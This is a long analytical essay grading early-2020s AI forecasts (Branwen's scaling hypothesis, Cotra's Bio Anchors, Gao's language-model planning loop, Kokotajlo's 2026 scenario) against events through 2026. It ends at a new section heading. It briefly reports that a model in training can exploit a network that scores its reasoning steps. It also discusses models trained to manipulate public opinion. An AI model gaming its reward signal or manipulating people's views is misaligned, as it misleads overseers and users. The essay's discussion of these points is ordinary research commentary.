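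In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of the criticisms but withdrew the claim that the paper was about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable. Nostalgebraist also admitted being surprised that OpenAI had really meant people to use the model by typing instructions to it, and soon sold access on that basis.

The forecast about extra training was partly right. Every leading developer now trains its models heavily after pretraining, as the objection implied they would need to. But they train one model for everybody, and users then instruct it in ordinary language, which nostalgebraist had dismissed as impractical. A reader who believed Branwen in 2020 would have been less surprised by the following six years than one who believed nostalgebraist, though the difference is smaller than the essay's tone suggests.

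### More text for each parameter

In 2022 DeepMind corrected the usual way of splitting a fixed compute budget between a bigger network and more text. It trained over 400 models with different mixtures and found that the two should grow in equal proportion, at around twenty tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than two. DeepMind then used this ratio to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Chinchilla beat a DeepMind model four times its size that had used the same compute.

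The 2020 curve described networks trained on too little text for their size, so developers could build better models than it predicted without using more compute. This finding also changes how to read Branwen's sentence about a transformer a hundred times the size of GPT-3 with a hundred times the data. The first section left that claim open because the closed laboratories publish neither model size nor the amount of training data, but it can be examined more closely using open-weight models.

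| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Operations in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Branwen's imagined model | 17.5 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²⁷ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

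For the best-documented models, Branwen predicted the amount of data almost exactly but overestimated the number of parameters, even counting those that DeepSeek's model leaves inactive. DeepSeek's pretraining used about thirty times as much compute as GPT-3's, while Branwen's model would have needed ten thousand times as much.

In a note to the essay, Branwen also dismissed mixture-of-experts networks as "a few hundred shallow models glued back-to-back". This was wrong, since most large models now use that design. By May 2022 Branwen had partly changed position. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) predicted that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would remain the largest dense transformer, and it has remained so as far as published designs show.

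Branwen's sentence deserves more credit for proposing to start with a huge network that had already learned about the world by prediction, and then train it by reward. In the early 2020s, programs that learned mainly by reward were tiny. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, had 139 million and 158 million parameters, according to *Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe*, and enlarging such networks often failed to help and sometimes made them worse. The essay's introduction says more generally that large models trained by prediction would be "vital components" of later systems. Both claims proved correct. The second was safer, though in 2020 many researchers still expected reward-trained agents to be built some other way.

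### The arms race and the rival laboratories

Branwen was less accurate about how people would react. The 2020 summary calls it unlikely that GPT-3 would lead many organisations to change their research philosophies, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". That prediction was wrong, and it was disputed at the time. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* reports that after the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers, many people in AI safety feared a race.

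The first half of the forecast failed within two years. By the time *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* appeared, several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3, and Google's two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, were giving priority to scaling. The follow-up made a related mistake by predicting that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later. In a later note, Branwen calls this mistake "the most important wrong prediction" and ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that startled the United States into a space race. Google merged its two laboratories and had them build a competitor, Gemini.

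The October 2025 note, "Roughly, yes", answers a question that begins by asking whether GPT-3 will start an arms race, so it contradicts the doubt in the same essay's summary. It is fairer to say that there was a race but ChatGPT started it, which makes the doubt wrong and the "yes" slightly generous.

Branwen's comparison of OpenAI and DeepMind has a similar weakness. Branwen wrote that OpenAI believed in scaling, while DeepMind expected to work out the brain's algorithms one module at a time. This was a plausible description of 2020 and would explain why the smaller company built GPT-3 first, but as a forecast it was soon out of date. Branwen expected DeepMind's programme to take another decade or two of steady work, and thought OpenAI's rivals were too set in their ways to catch up in time. DeepMind published its own scaling results for language models in 2021, and Gemini is now one of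 the leading families of models. The modular blueprint was wrong regardless of who believed in it, because the same network now handles language, images and planning.

Both mistakes rest on the idea that OpenAI's advantage was conviction, which rivals could not buy. But a rival doesn't need conviction once it can see that something works. Branwen quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's remark that the one real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built, and applying that remark to GPT-3 would have led to a better forecast.

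### Whether the claim about abilities could fail

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, raise a problem that further successes of scaling can't solve. They divide the hypothesis into a weak and a strong version, though they use these labels differently from Branwen. The weak version says that error falls as a power of training compute. It is easy to test, because the curve could flatten, but they find it uninteresting on its own. The strong version says that new abilities appear suddenly and without warning as the error falls. They argue that nobody can refute this version, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If a larger model does nothing new, a believer can always say that the next one might.

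They add that the suddenness may come from how researchers score the tests, and cite experiments from 2023 in which apparent jumps in arithmetic disappeared under a different measure. Steady improvement can look sudden when a test counts only completely correct answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*. Its score is then *p*⁵, so as *p* rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%.

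The criticism applies to Branwen's essay, in which he predicts more sophisticated behaviour without naming any. But the prediction still has content. Critics at the time expected abilities to stall, and the essay would look wrong now if larger models had kept lowering their error from 2020 to 2026 without doing anything new. An unbounded claim becomes testable once someone attaches a period or a budget to it, and comparing it with a rival view also helps make it testable.

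A harder problem is that the effect of scale since 2020 is difficult to isolate, because developers added compute while also changing the data, the network architecture and the training, including the reinforcement learning and chain of thought that define current systems. No company has published a model trained by GPT-3's method with a thousand times the compute. If the strong scaling hypothesis means that a good network needs only size and varied data, its rating is "partial". Pretraining continued to produce broad ability, but every leading developer still found reasons to add something else.

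Scale has not yet solved some problems. Branwen predicted in 2022 that the ability to keep learning would "just" happen when a model trained continuously, and that the largest vision models would stop being fooled by images designed to trick them. According to later notes, the prediction about continual learning has good support in research but the ability is not used in practice, and the prediction about vision models remains unproven.

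### A forecast that put numbers on compute

A forecast with dates can test the compute premise more strictly than an essay can, because its author has to put a number on each assumption. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote *Biological Anchors*, a report that tried to calculate when someone could afford to train an AI capable of transforming the world.

Cotra first estimated the compute such a training run would need with the methods of 2020. Since nobody knew, she used several comparisons with biology and took a weighted average. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and assumed that the AI would have to learn tasks lasting seconds, weeks or years, with longer tasks demanding more training. Another used all the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution, most of it in tiny worms called nematodes. She then projected how much compute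 a developer could bring to bear each year, from three trends:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in operations per dollar × algorithmic progress.

Algorithmic progress is the decline over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. The forecast date is the year when the supply of compute reaches the amount required. Cotra's median forecast was the early 2050s.

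In February 2026 Scott Alexander revisited Cotra's report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox that compared her assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. Her big error was on algorithmic progress, which she assumed would be about 30% a year, while the measured figure was about 200%, a tripling.

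Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. It grew by a factor of 10.7, about three times the forecast. Most of that gap comes from algorithmic progress, which multiplied effective compute by 3.0 a year instead of the predicted 1.3, a difference of about 2.3 times. The remaining factor of 1.3 comes from smaller errors, such as leaving out the growing length of training runs. Over six years, algorithmic progress at the predicted rate would multiply effective compute by about 5, while the actual rate would multiply it by about 730. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version of the model, the forecast moved to 2030.

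Cotra's low figure came mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network of 2012, had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 70% a year. She then lowered the rate further, reasoning that researchers could aim directly at a narrow test but not at a transformative system. Later research found that measured progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where the simplest improvements have already been made, and matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2020. Cotra had acknowledged that this was the part of the model she had studied least.

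Branwen had used the same study, which *May 2020 News* lists alongside the GPT-3 essay. In a footnote, Branwen used the 16-month rate to estimate that a model that could predict text as well as a person would cost a billion dollars in 2038. Branwen also gave a date of 2027, which assumed that the largest training runs would keep doubling every 3.4 months, and called the whole extrapolation irresponsible. Two authors with quite different methods took their rate of progress from a single measurement of image classifiers, which made both forecasts too slow.

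Alexander concludes that the premises held up but one parameter made the answer wrong. nostalgebraist had criticized that parameter before anyone knew the outcome, and Marius Hobbhahn, another early commenter, had warned that using single values for such uncertain quantities would make the model overconfident. The original forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most people in the field now expect.

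Critics of the review thought it was too lenient on Cotra. Estimating an unknown number by multiplying rough guesses works because the errors partly cancel. If each of five guesses is typically wrong by a factor of two, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2^√5 ≈ 4.7. But this assumes that every guess has some connection with the answer, and the critics saw none between nematodes and the cost of training an AI. Alexander had anticipated this objection, arguing that the extreme comparisons cancel out, so dropping them barely changes the result. The critics thought this was luck and didn't show that the method was sound.

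The other disagreement is more directly about scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the report at the time, partly because he expected researchers to find a new approach that would make its calculations irrelevant. Alexander thinks this hasn't happened, and treats the reasoning models of 2024 as a kink in the trend. His critics replied that these models were the kind of discovery Yudkowsky had meant, and that GPT-5 probably took no more than about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas earlier generations had increased it a hundredfold. One defender of Cotra answered that longer reasoning gave the field about two years of progress almost for free, but that running it soon costs more than hiring people, so training still matters more in the long run.

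The critics have the stronger case about the forecast. Models can now improve by thinking longer, after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Cotra didn't measure this kind of improvement, and Branwen's formula doesn't include it. But the method needs a strong pretrained network to start from and a great deal of compute to run, so it is weak evidence that researchers have abandoned scale.

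### Compute or algorithms

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on 4 December 2026, he wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

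That limit, 10²⁶ operations, is about 320 times GPT-3's training compute. A network with a hundred times GPT-3's active parameters and a hundred times its data would need 10,000 times the compute, so none of those models can have both. The limit is also well short of the thousandfold increase that Branwen imagined for the next generation after GPT-3. Branwen's formula gives a loss of 1.31 at the limit, 24% below GPT-3's. With the methods of 2020, the compute behind any of those models would therefore have produced at most about one more improvement like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The improvement from GPT-3 to agents that finish days of engineering work looks considerably larger.

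Outside estimates also attribute a large share of the progress to algorithms, but they disagree about its size. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year, twice the figure in Alexander's review. Epoch AI estimates that physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year, or 1.8 doublings. A threefold algorithmic gain adds 1.6 doublings and a sixfold gain adds 2.6, so algorithms contributed somewhat less than half of the combined growth on the lower estimate and nearly 60% on the higher. If outsiders have also been overestimating how fast training runs grew, the share due to algorithms is even higher.

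Whether this weakens the bet depends on what Branwen was betting on. Branwen did expect better algorithms, writing in the essay's introduction that models could become much more powerful because GPT-3's design was old, flawed and "far from an 'ideal' Transformer". But the essay treats better algorithms mainly as a way to get the same results with less compute, and a footnote calls compute the critical factor. Kaplan's account leaves less room for that. Measuring progress in effective compute also makes Branwen's view look stronger, because it converts every improvement into an equivalent amount of hardware, even one that more hardware might never have produced. Reward training on checkable problems may be such an improvement. Nobody knows how much training on text prediction it would take to get the same reasoning, or whether any affordable amount would be enough.

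But researchers also need compute to find good algorithms. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Branwen gives the example of the computer scientist Peter Norvig, who built a neural network with his friends as a student around 1981. He ran it on a real problem for a night and a day, saw it fail, and went back to hand-written knowledge. The idea was sound, but they had too little compute to find that out. Branwen estimates that a 2020 graphics chip would have run the entire experiment in less than a millisecond.

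The bet on scale was therefore a good guide to what kind of system to build in 2020. One general network, pretrained on an enormous variety of data, became the basis of every leading system, and the companies that spent heavily on this approach were right to. The bet was a much worse guide to where later progress would come from, because roughly half of the gains in GPT-3's successors, and perhaps more, came from sources other than scale.

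## Did language models in planning loops become the agents that were proposed?

Language models in planning loops only partly became the agents that were proposed. The agents of 2026 keep notes in plain text, split large jobs into small ones and act through a command line, much as Leo Gao proposed in August 2020. Gao's design relied on searching a tree of possible futures for planning, but as far as outsiders can tell, current agents don't run such a search before each action. Developers instead used reinforcement learning to give them the ability to plan. Daniel Kokotajlo came closer a year after Gao with a scenario in which companies train the whole system by reward, although he expected them to train it on games.

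### The loop, step by step

Like Branwen, Gao thought a network trained to predict text would learn a good deal about how the world works. A user can draw on that knowledge by describing a situation and letting the model continue the text. Gao expected the continuation to roughly match what an average person thinks would happen next.

*Building AGI Using Language Models* uses the example goal of owning as many paperclips as possible, a stock case in AI safety of a machine that pursues a pointless goal too well. The design splits the question of which action would bring in the most paperclips into smaller questions for the language model, and an ordinary program combines the answers. Gao rejected asking the model the whole question at once because it probably couldn't consider enough of what might happen next.

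The program first describes the agent's situation and has the model complete a list of possible actions. It then describes a whole course of action and has the model predict the result. In Gao's example, the agent goes to eBay, sorts the paperclips by price and spends $100 on the first item, and the model has to estimate how many paperclips the agent will end up with. A Go program similarly needs promising moves and an estimate of how good a position is, and DeepMind had trained networks to supply them. Gao hoped that prompting a language model would be enough to get both.

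With these answers, the program can run Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used to choose its moves. The program simulates many sequences of actions, averages the rewards that follow each possible first action, and picks the action with the highest average.

The chosen action will probably be vague, such as "figure out the cheapest way to buy paperclips", so the model splits it into sub-goals, such as finding the cheapest paperclips on Amazon. It then turns these into code, keypresses or shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system).

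Each observation has to be converted into text. Gao suggested using the raw HTML for web pages and, for screenshots, iGPT, an image network that OpenAI had built on the same design as GPT-2. The model summarises each observation and adds the important part to a running description of the agent's state. It periodically removes old material to make room.

### What the search costs

Suppose the agent has $100, and the program asks for five options at every point and looks four steps ahead. The first five options might be eBay, Amazon, an office wholesaler, a local shop, and a roll of wire to bend by hand. Each leads to five further choices, and so on, which makes

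5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 paths.

To build this tree, the program has to call the model 781 times before the agent takes its first action. It makes 156 calls to list options, one at the start and one in each of the 5, 25 and 125 situations that follow, and 625 calls to estimate how many paperclips each path would produce.

After the first action, the program can keep the branch it chose, but this saves few calls because most of them are made in the last layer. The branch has 125 ends, and looking one step beyond them takes 125 requests for options and 625 estimates, or 750 calls. A job of fifty actions would therefore need about 37,500 calls, compared with fifty for an agent that just writes its next action each time. Looking ten steps ahead instead of four would raise the number of paths to almost ten million.

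Monte Carlo tree search avoids most of this expense by sampling. At each branching point, a common version of the method follows the option with the highest value of

average reward so far + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of trials that have passed through the point, *n* is the number that took this option, and *c* sets how much the program explores. Put rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and let *c* be 0.5. If 60 of the first 100 trials went to eBay and averaged 0.70, eBay scores 0.84. If only five went to the wholesaler and averaged 0.55, the wholesaler scores 1.03, so the program tries it next. Most trials end up on promising branches, and a few dozen may be enough where a full search needs 625.

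Sampling doesn't help with bad estimates, though, which were probably the bigger problem. Gao's program has only the model's prediction of what an imagined action would do. If the model predicts each step correctly 90% of the time, it gets a four-step sequence right 66% of the time and a ten-step sequence 35% of the time. A Go program doesn't have this difficulty, because the rules determine which position follows each move.

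A wide search also tends to select paths whose value the model overestimates. Suppose that each of the 625 paths would actually produce 10,000 paperclips, and that the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2,000. The highest estimate will then be about 16,200, only because its error is the largest. The more paths the program compares, the larger this overestimate tends to be.

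### A simpler proposal from the same year

ChristianKl, a forum user, also proposed an agent built on GPT-3 in *From GPT to AGI* (2020), which starts with a warning that it is a shower thought from someone without much knowledge. The idea came from AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. Players could write a short passage, called the pin item, which the game placed in the model's input at every turn. If the passage stated a goal, GPT-3 would steer the story towards it, sometimes faster than the player wanted.

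ChristianKl suggested letting the model use console commands to edit this passage, which would serve as its short-term and medium-term memory. The agent could also query Google from the console, and people would mentor it at first. ChristianKl named two uses in the post, cyberwar and writing newspaper articles from material found online.

Agents now have all the main parts of this design: a file of notes that the model can edit, a command line and web search. The mentoring loosely resembles training on human feedback. ChristianKl didn't propose a tree search or reward estimates, so a reader who believed this post would have been less surprised by today's agents than one who believed Gao's. But the post is only a few paragraphs long and contains far fewer claims than Gao's that could have turned out wrong.

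Gao also deserves less credit for predicting text memory and shell commands, because somebody with little knowledge of the field had the same ideas in the same year, so they can't have been hard to think of. OpenAI's website already showed GPT-3 turning ordinary English into shell commands.

The replies to ChristianKl also hold up well. One reader warned that even a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters could need 300 gigabytes of memory for attention over a window of 30,000 tokens, so long windows would require more efficient attention or a different architecture. Developers have since used both.

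Another reader, who had written the AI Dungeon guide that ChristianKl used, doubted that a model could pick out the most important text and feed it back to itself usefully. GPT-3 already tended to get stuck on a phrase and repeat it. The reader thought the idea would need a heavily supervised step to teach the model what to keep. The doubt was reasonable, and the first agents had similar trouble.

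### The first working versions

*ReAct*, published in October 2022, describes one of the first general loops of this kind. The model writes a thought, then an action such as looking up a Wikipedia page, and reads the result before writing the next thought. It follows a single path rather than searching a tree, and corrects its course along the way. The loop did better than a model that produced actions without reasoning, both at answering questions that require facts from several articles and at checking whether claims are true. It did only about as well as a model that reasoned without looking anything up, and combining the two methods gave the best results.

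AutoGPT, an open-source program from March 2023, made the idea of running a language model in a planning loop famous. It gave GPT-4 a goal and repeatedly prompted it to choose its next command. The model could search the web and use saved files. Many people tried it, and many of them saw it repeat itself without making progress.

Tree of Thoughts, published in May 2023, was the closest to Gao's loop. The model proposes several possible next steps and rates them, and a program decides which to explore further. In the Game of 24, where players make 24 from four numbers, GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles with an ordinary chain of thought and 74% with the search. Explicit search can therefore help a great deal, but this puzzle suits it unusually well because it has three advantages that buying paperclips lacks: a game lasts three steps, arithmetic gives the exact result of each step, and the model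 can often recognize when the remaining numbers can't make 24.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) cast doubt on how much planning the simpler loops did. It tested ReAct on tasks such as AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores. ReAct succeeded mainly because the worked examples in its prompt closely resembled the task, not because it mixed reasoning with actions. Changes as small as replacing words with synonyms could hurt its performance. Prompting a model in a loop was apparently not enough to make it a good planner.

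### Why training replaced the search

The best public evidence on search comes from DeepSeek, which tried both methods on the same kind of problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists Monte Carlo tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. The developers had the model mark the steps of its reasoning, then searched over those steps using a value model, a second network that estimated how promising each partial solution was. They trained both networks on the answers the search found and repeated the process, as DeepMind had done with Go.

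One obstacle to the search was the enormous number of ways a text can continue. The other, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), was the difficulty of training a value model to judge small steps. The value model guides the whole search, so a weak one kept the system from improving itself over repeated rounds. DeepSeek had similar trouble when it tried to reward individual steps of reasoning. It is hard to define a step or tell whether an intermediate one is correct, and the model can easily exploit a network that judges its steps.

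These failures count against the part of Gao's design that estimates how much reward a course of action would bring. They don't refute it, because DeepSeek searched over steps in a mathematical argument, while Gao's design would search over actions in the world. But both need good estimates of how unfinished attempts will turn out, and these should be easier to make in mathematics.

The method that worked rewards complete solutions for a correct final answer and needs no such estimates. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that the model came to explore alternative approaches during this training. In effect, it does some searching inside its chain of thought by trying an idea, finding a contradiction and going back. The amount of computation depends on how much the model writes, and the model can drop a bad idea after one sentence.

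Researchers still use explicit search. *DeepSearch* (2025) adds tree search to the reinforcement learning of a small mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematical tests, a record for its size, and training took 5.7 times fewer hours of computing. Here the search helps train the model, whereas Gao wanted it to run every time the agent made a decision.

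| Step in Gao's design | Score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A program asks the model for a list of possible actions | Partial | Models consider alternatives in their chain of thought, but no program collects a list |
| It asks how much reward each course would bring | Miss | Rewards mostly come from checking finished work during training |
| It searches the tree of possibilities | Miss | Agents take one action, look at the result and continue, as far as outsiders can tell |
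| The model splits the chosen action into sub-goals | Hit | Models write plans and give parts of them to subagents |
| The agent's state is text that the model summarises and prunes | Hit | Compaction and note files do this |
| Separate modules turn screenshots and web pages into text | Partial | Web pages often arrive as text, but leading models take in screenshots as images |
| The agent acts through code, shell commands or keypresses | Hit | All of these are standard |

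Gao's riskiest assumption, that bigger models would understand the world much better, also proved correct. Gao expected to find out whether it was true as models with one, ten and a hundred trillion parameters appeared. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses only 104 billion of them on each token. Useful agents therefore arrived near the bottom of that range, partly because developers did more than make the models bigger.

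Gao's main claim was that a loop of this kind would turn a model with a good enough understanding of the world into an agent. Its rating is "partial" because loops did turn models into agents, but these loops are simpler than Gao's, and the models in them have been trained extensively to act. Nobody has published a test of Gao's full loop using a current model with only its pretraining, so it is unclear how far prompting alone would have gone. In a footnote, Gao suggested fine-tuning the model if "just asking nicely" and giving examples didn't work, which turned out to be closer to what was built over the next six years than the search in the main text.

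### Notes to self and bureaucracies

Training is central to Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 looks like*. The scenario likens one pass through a language model to a snap judgement. To get something closer to reasoning, engineers have the model write notes to itself, with each pass building on the notes from the last. Kokotajlo told Collier that this is basically chain of thought, a term he didn't use in the story.

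His bureaucracies are arrangements of many such calls. In the chapter for 2022, people dream of telling an assistant to buy them a USB stick. One small bureaucracy does the shopping by searching the web, comparing prices and reviews, and placing the order. A larger one receives the user's request and uses the shopping bureaucracy when needed.

The important step comes in the chapter for 2025, where engineers put a large pretrained network inside a bureaucracy, replace some of the hand-written prompts with trained components, and train the whole system by reinforcement learning until it pursues tasks "in a sort of agentic way". By then, making models bigger is out of fashion, and companies compete to make them run longer before they answer. Real companies made models run longer in this way with reasoning models, at about the time he predicted.

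| Feature of 2026 systems | Gao (2020) | ChristianKl (2020) | Kokotajlo (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large pretrained network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training to follow instructions and preferences | Only as a fallback | In part, as mentoring | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | No | No | In part, on games |
| Long chain of thought | No | No | Yes |
| Tools | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Memory as text | Yes | Yes | In part, as notes between passes |
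| Teams of copies | No | No | Yes |
| Fixed weights within a version | Assumed | Assumed | Mostly, with monthly updates |

Kokotajlo had the advantage of writing a year later, but his blueprint covers more of the eight features than any other discussed so far. For the last row, companies in his scenario are trying in 2025 to make their systems learn better while in use, which is still a research problem. But in 2026 his users download a new version every month, which is closer to how companies release models now.

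He was slightly too pessimistic about the notes. He predicted that in 2024 they wouldn't work nearly as well as people had hoped, even with fine-tuning, because the model would go off topic and start producing gibberish. That is a fair description of AutoGPT in 2023, but by late 2024 reasoning models could write long chains of thought and stay on topic.

Kokotajlo's prediction about bureaucracies is harder to score. He imagined experts inventing ever cleverer arrangements of model calls and testing them by trial and error. In 2025, however, much of the improvement came from training a single model to reason for longer, and in the teams of 2026 a lead model writes the instructions for its subagents. His claim that many calls would work together is a hit, but his claim that progress would depend on experts designing the arrangement is at best a partial hit.

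### The 2025 grading

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a forum post from February 2025, grades the predictions in the chapters for 2022 to 2024.

| Grade | 2022 chapter | 2023 chapter | 2024 chapter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The post's total row lists 8 predictions as partly right and 6 as wrong, which with the 19 right makes 33, but it gives the total as 35. The grader had recorded 33 predictions and then accepted two more that a language model found in the text, so perhaps only some of the figures were updated.

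By the yearly figures, 54% of the predictions were right and 20% were wrong. The share that was right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected when each chapter builds on the previous one's guesses. This is still a strong record, given that the author expected the story to diverge from reality quickly.

The scores are less exact than they look. One person graded everything in about an hour, mostly by intuition, with an occasional web search. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who was working with Kokotajlo at the time, commented on the scores but didn't review them all carefully. The grader also decided what counted as a prediction, and included "The hype is building", which was easy to get right.

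Each prediction received 0, 1 or 2 points for correctness. The post reports an average of 1.43, but the yearly figures give (2 × 19 + 9) / 35 = 1.34. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 on the same scale in an earlier study of futurists. The grader called that comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead.

Another reader could easily have given different scores. The grader counted the prediction that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024 among the most impressive. Collier counted it as a failure because companies did train some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed with her. Another of the grader's favourites has better support. Kokotajlo wrote that the largest training run by 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and a commenter pointed to xAI's Grok-2, at about 3 × 10²⁵.

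The credit the scenario deserves for its correct predictions depends on what informed people thought in 2021. Thane (2025), a forum commenter who found the scenario surprisingly prescient, asked whether the best-informed people of the time would have thought it ordinary. Kokotajlo answered that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him it seemed about right. This is his own recollection of what a small group said, but it suggests that some of his claims seemed bolder to the public than to the people building the models.

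The grader noticed that the technical predictions did better than those about society, and that Kokotajlo tended to underestimate the technology. Kokotajlo has said that he also underestimated its use. The scenario has hundreds of millions of people talking regularly to chatbots in 2026, but he told Collier early that year that billions already did.

### Games, factories and algorithms

The scenario's largest technical error is its choice of training tasks. Kokotajlo expected the breakthrough to come from Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and break alliances. In the scenario, a million people play against the AI online, and companies then train their models on video games. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that developers would combine language models with reward training, but they used mathematics, coding and web research instead of games.

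Diplomacy was a sensible guess because a game, like a coding problem, gives the trainer a clear result without anyone having to judge it, and Diplomacy also requires conversation. As Astral Codex Ten noted, a program beat human players in late 2022, three years ahead of the scenario. Meta built the program, Cicero, by joining a language model to a separate planning program, and it did not lead to the assistants of 2026. Kokotajlo recalls that Cicero's opponents didn't know they were playing a machine, and that its developers feared people would persuade it to give up its resources if they knew. He had already commented that Cicero came sooner than he expected but in a less general form.

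Models that play video games failed as a product because processing a constant stream of images is very expensive, and a company would earn little extra from a chatbot that plays Minecraft with its users. Kokotajlo said that he should have done more "napkin math" about the business.

He also overestimated how fast companies would build new chip factories, as he has acknowledged. According to the 2025 grading, seven opened between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

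A less noticed error is that the scenario underestimates algorithmic progress. In it, training a giant model in 2025 takes a tenth of the compute that it took in 2020. Kokotajlo got this figure by taking Ajeya Cotra's forecast and assuming about 50% faster progress. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, as in Scott Alexander's review of her report, the compute needed would fall to 1/243 in five years. Kokotajlo was right to predict faster progress than Cotra, but at that rate he still underestimated the reduction by a factor of about 24.

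### The propaganda that came late

Kokotajlo's most serious error outside technology was his forecast about political propaganda. In his scenario for 2024, Russia and others use language models to flood social media, and American campaigns train models on opinion polls. A model tries out a message, pollsters measure whether people who saw it moved towards the desired view, and the model is rewarded according to the change in opinion. By 2026 in the scenario, the internet has split into a few large territories, each with its own software, censorship and propaganda.

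None of this was prominent in 2024. Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, explained why AI had not defined that year's campaign. There were some incidents, including a robocall to New Hampshire voters that used an AI-generated version of President Biden's voice, and sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections. Those laws matched one small part of the scenario, its prediction of a patchwork of rules. Kokotajlo told Collier early in 2026 that he had "basically missed this".

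The American midterm elections that November make the miss look a little smaller. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, cites a count by the journalism institute Poynter that put the spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced 90% of the ads. The multiple is so large mostly because campaigns had spent so little before. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that researchers had found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024.

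The total is also small compared with spending on all election ads, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). Ads made with AI accounted for less than 3% of that. The $187 million is what campaigns paid to show the ads, and it doesn't measure how much AI went into them or whether they worked.

Some of the ads used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a picture of a handshake, but others were deepfakes. In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign showed a deepfake of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a speech he had never given. Rogelberg adds that over 70% of the AI videos in the researchers' October count carried no disclosure. Ads like these may not persuade many people. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, from June 2026,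 points to growing evidence that they can backfire on the candidates who use them.

Kokotajlo's scenario depends on models that learn from people's reactions which messages will change their minds. Television deepfakes are a cheaper way to make the misleading ads that campaigns have long run, and the spending figures contain no evidence of the models he described. His claim that AI persuasion would be widespread by the 2024 election therefore counts as a miss, as does his prediction of a divided internet. His broader claim that campaigns would use AI heavily by 2026 is partly correct.

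Kokotajlo's prediction about models trained to change people's opinions has been neither confirmed nor refuted. He thinks the hidden effect of AI on public opinion could be as large as he predicted or close to nothing. One reader of the interview argued that he was right, because flattering chatbots and recommendation systems already shape what people think. That reading is so broad that almost any influence would confirm the prediction. Campaigns' records of how they chose their messages, or platforms' data on automated accounts, would be a much better test, but neither is public.

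## Did general AI arrive as an oracle, a tool or an agent?

General AI first appeared in a form close to an oracle, and companies turned it into an agent within about three years of ChatGPT's release. Gao and Kokotajlo both assumed that people would want a machine that acts. Writers on AI safety had spent much of the previous decade arguing over whether anyone needed one, because a machine that only answers or advises might be almost as useful and much less dangerous. They disagreed about what people would buy, which is now fairly easy to judge, and about whether a machine can become intelligent without acting, which is harder to judge.

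### Bostrom's four types

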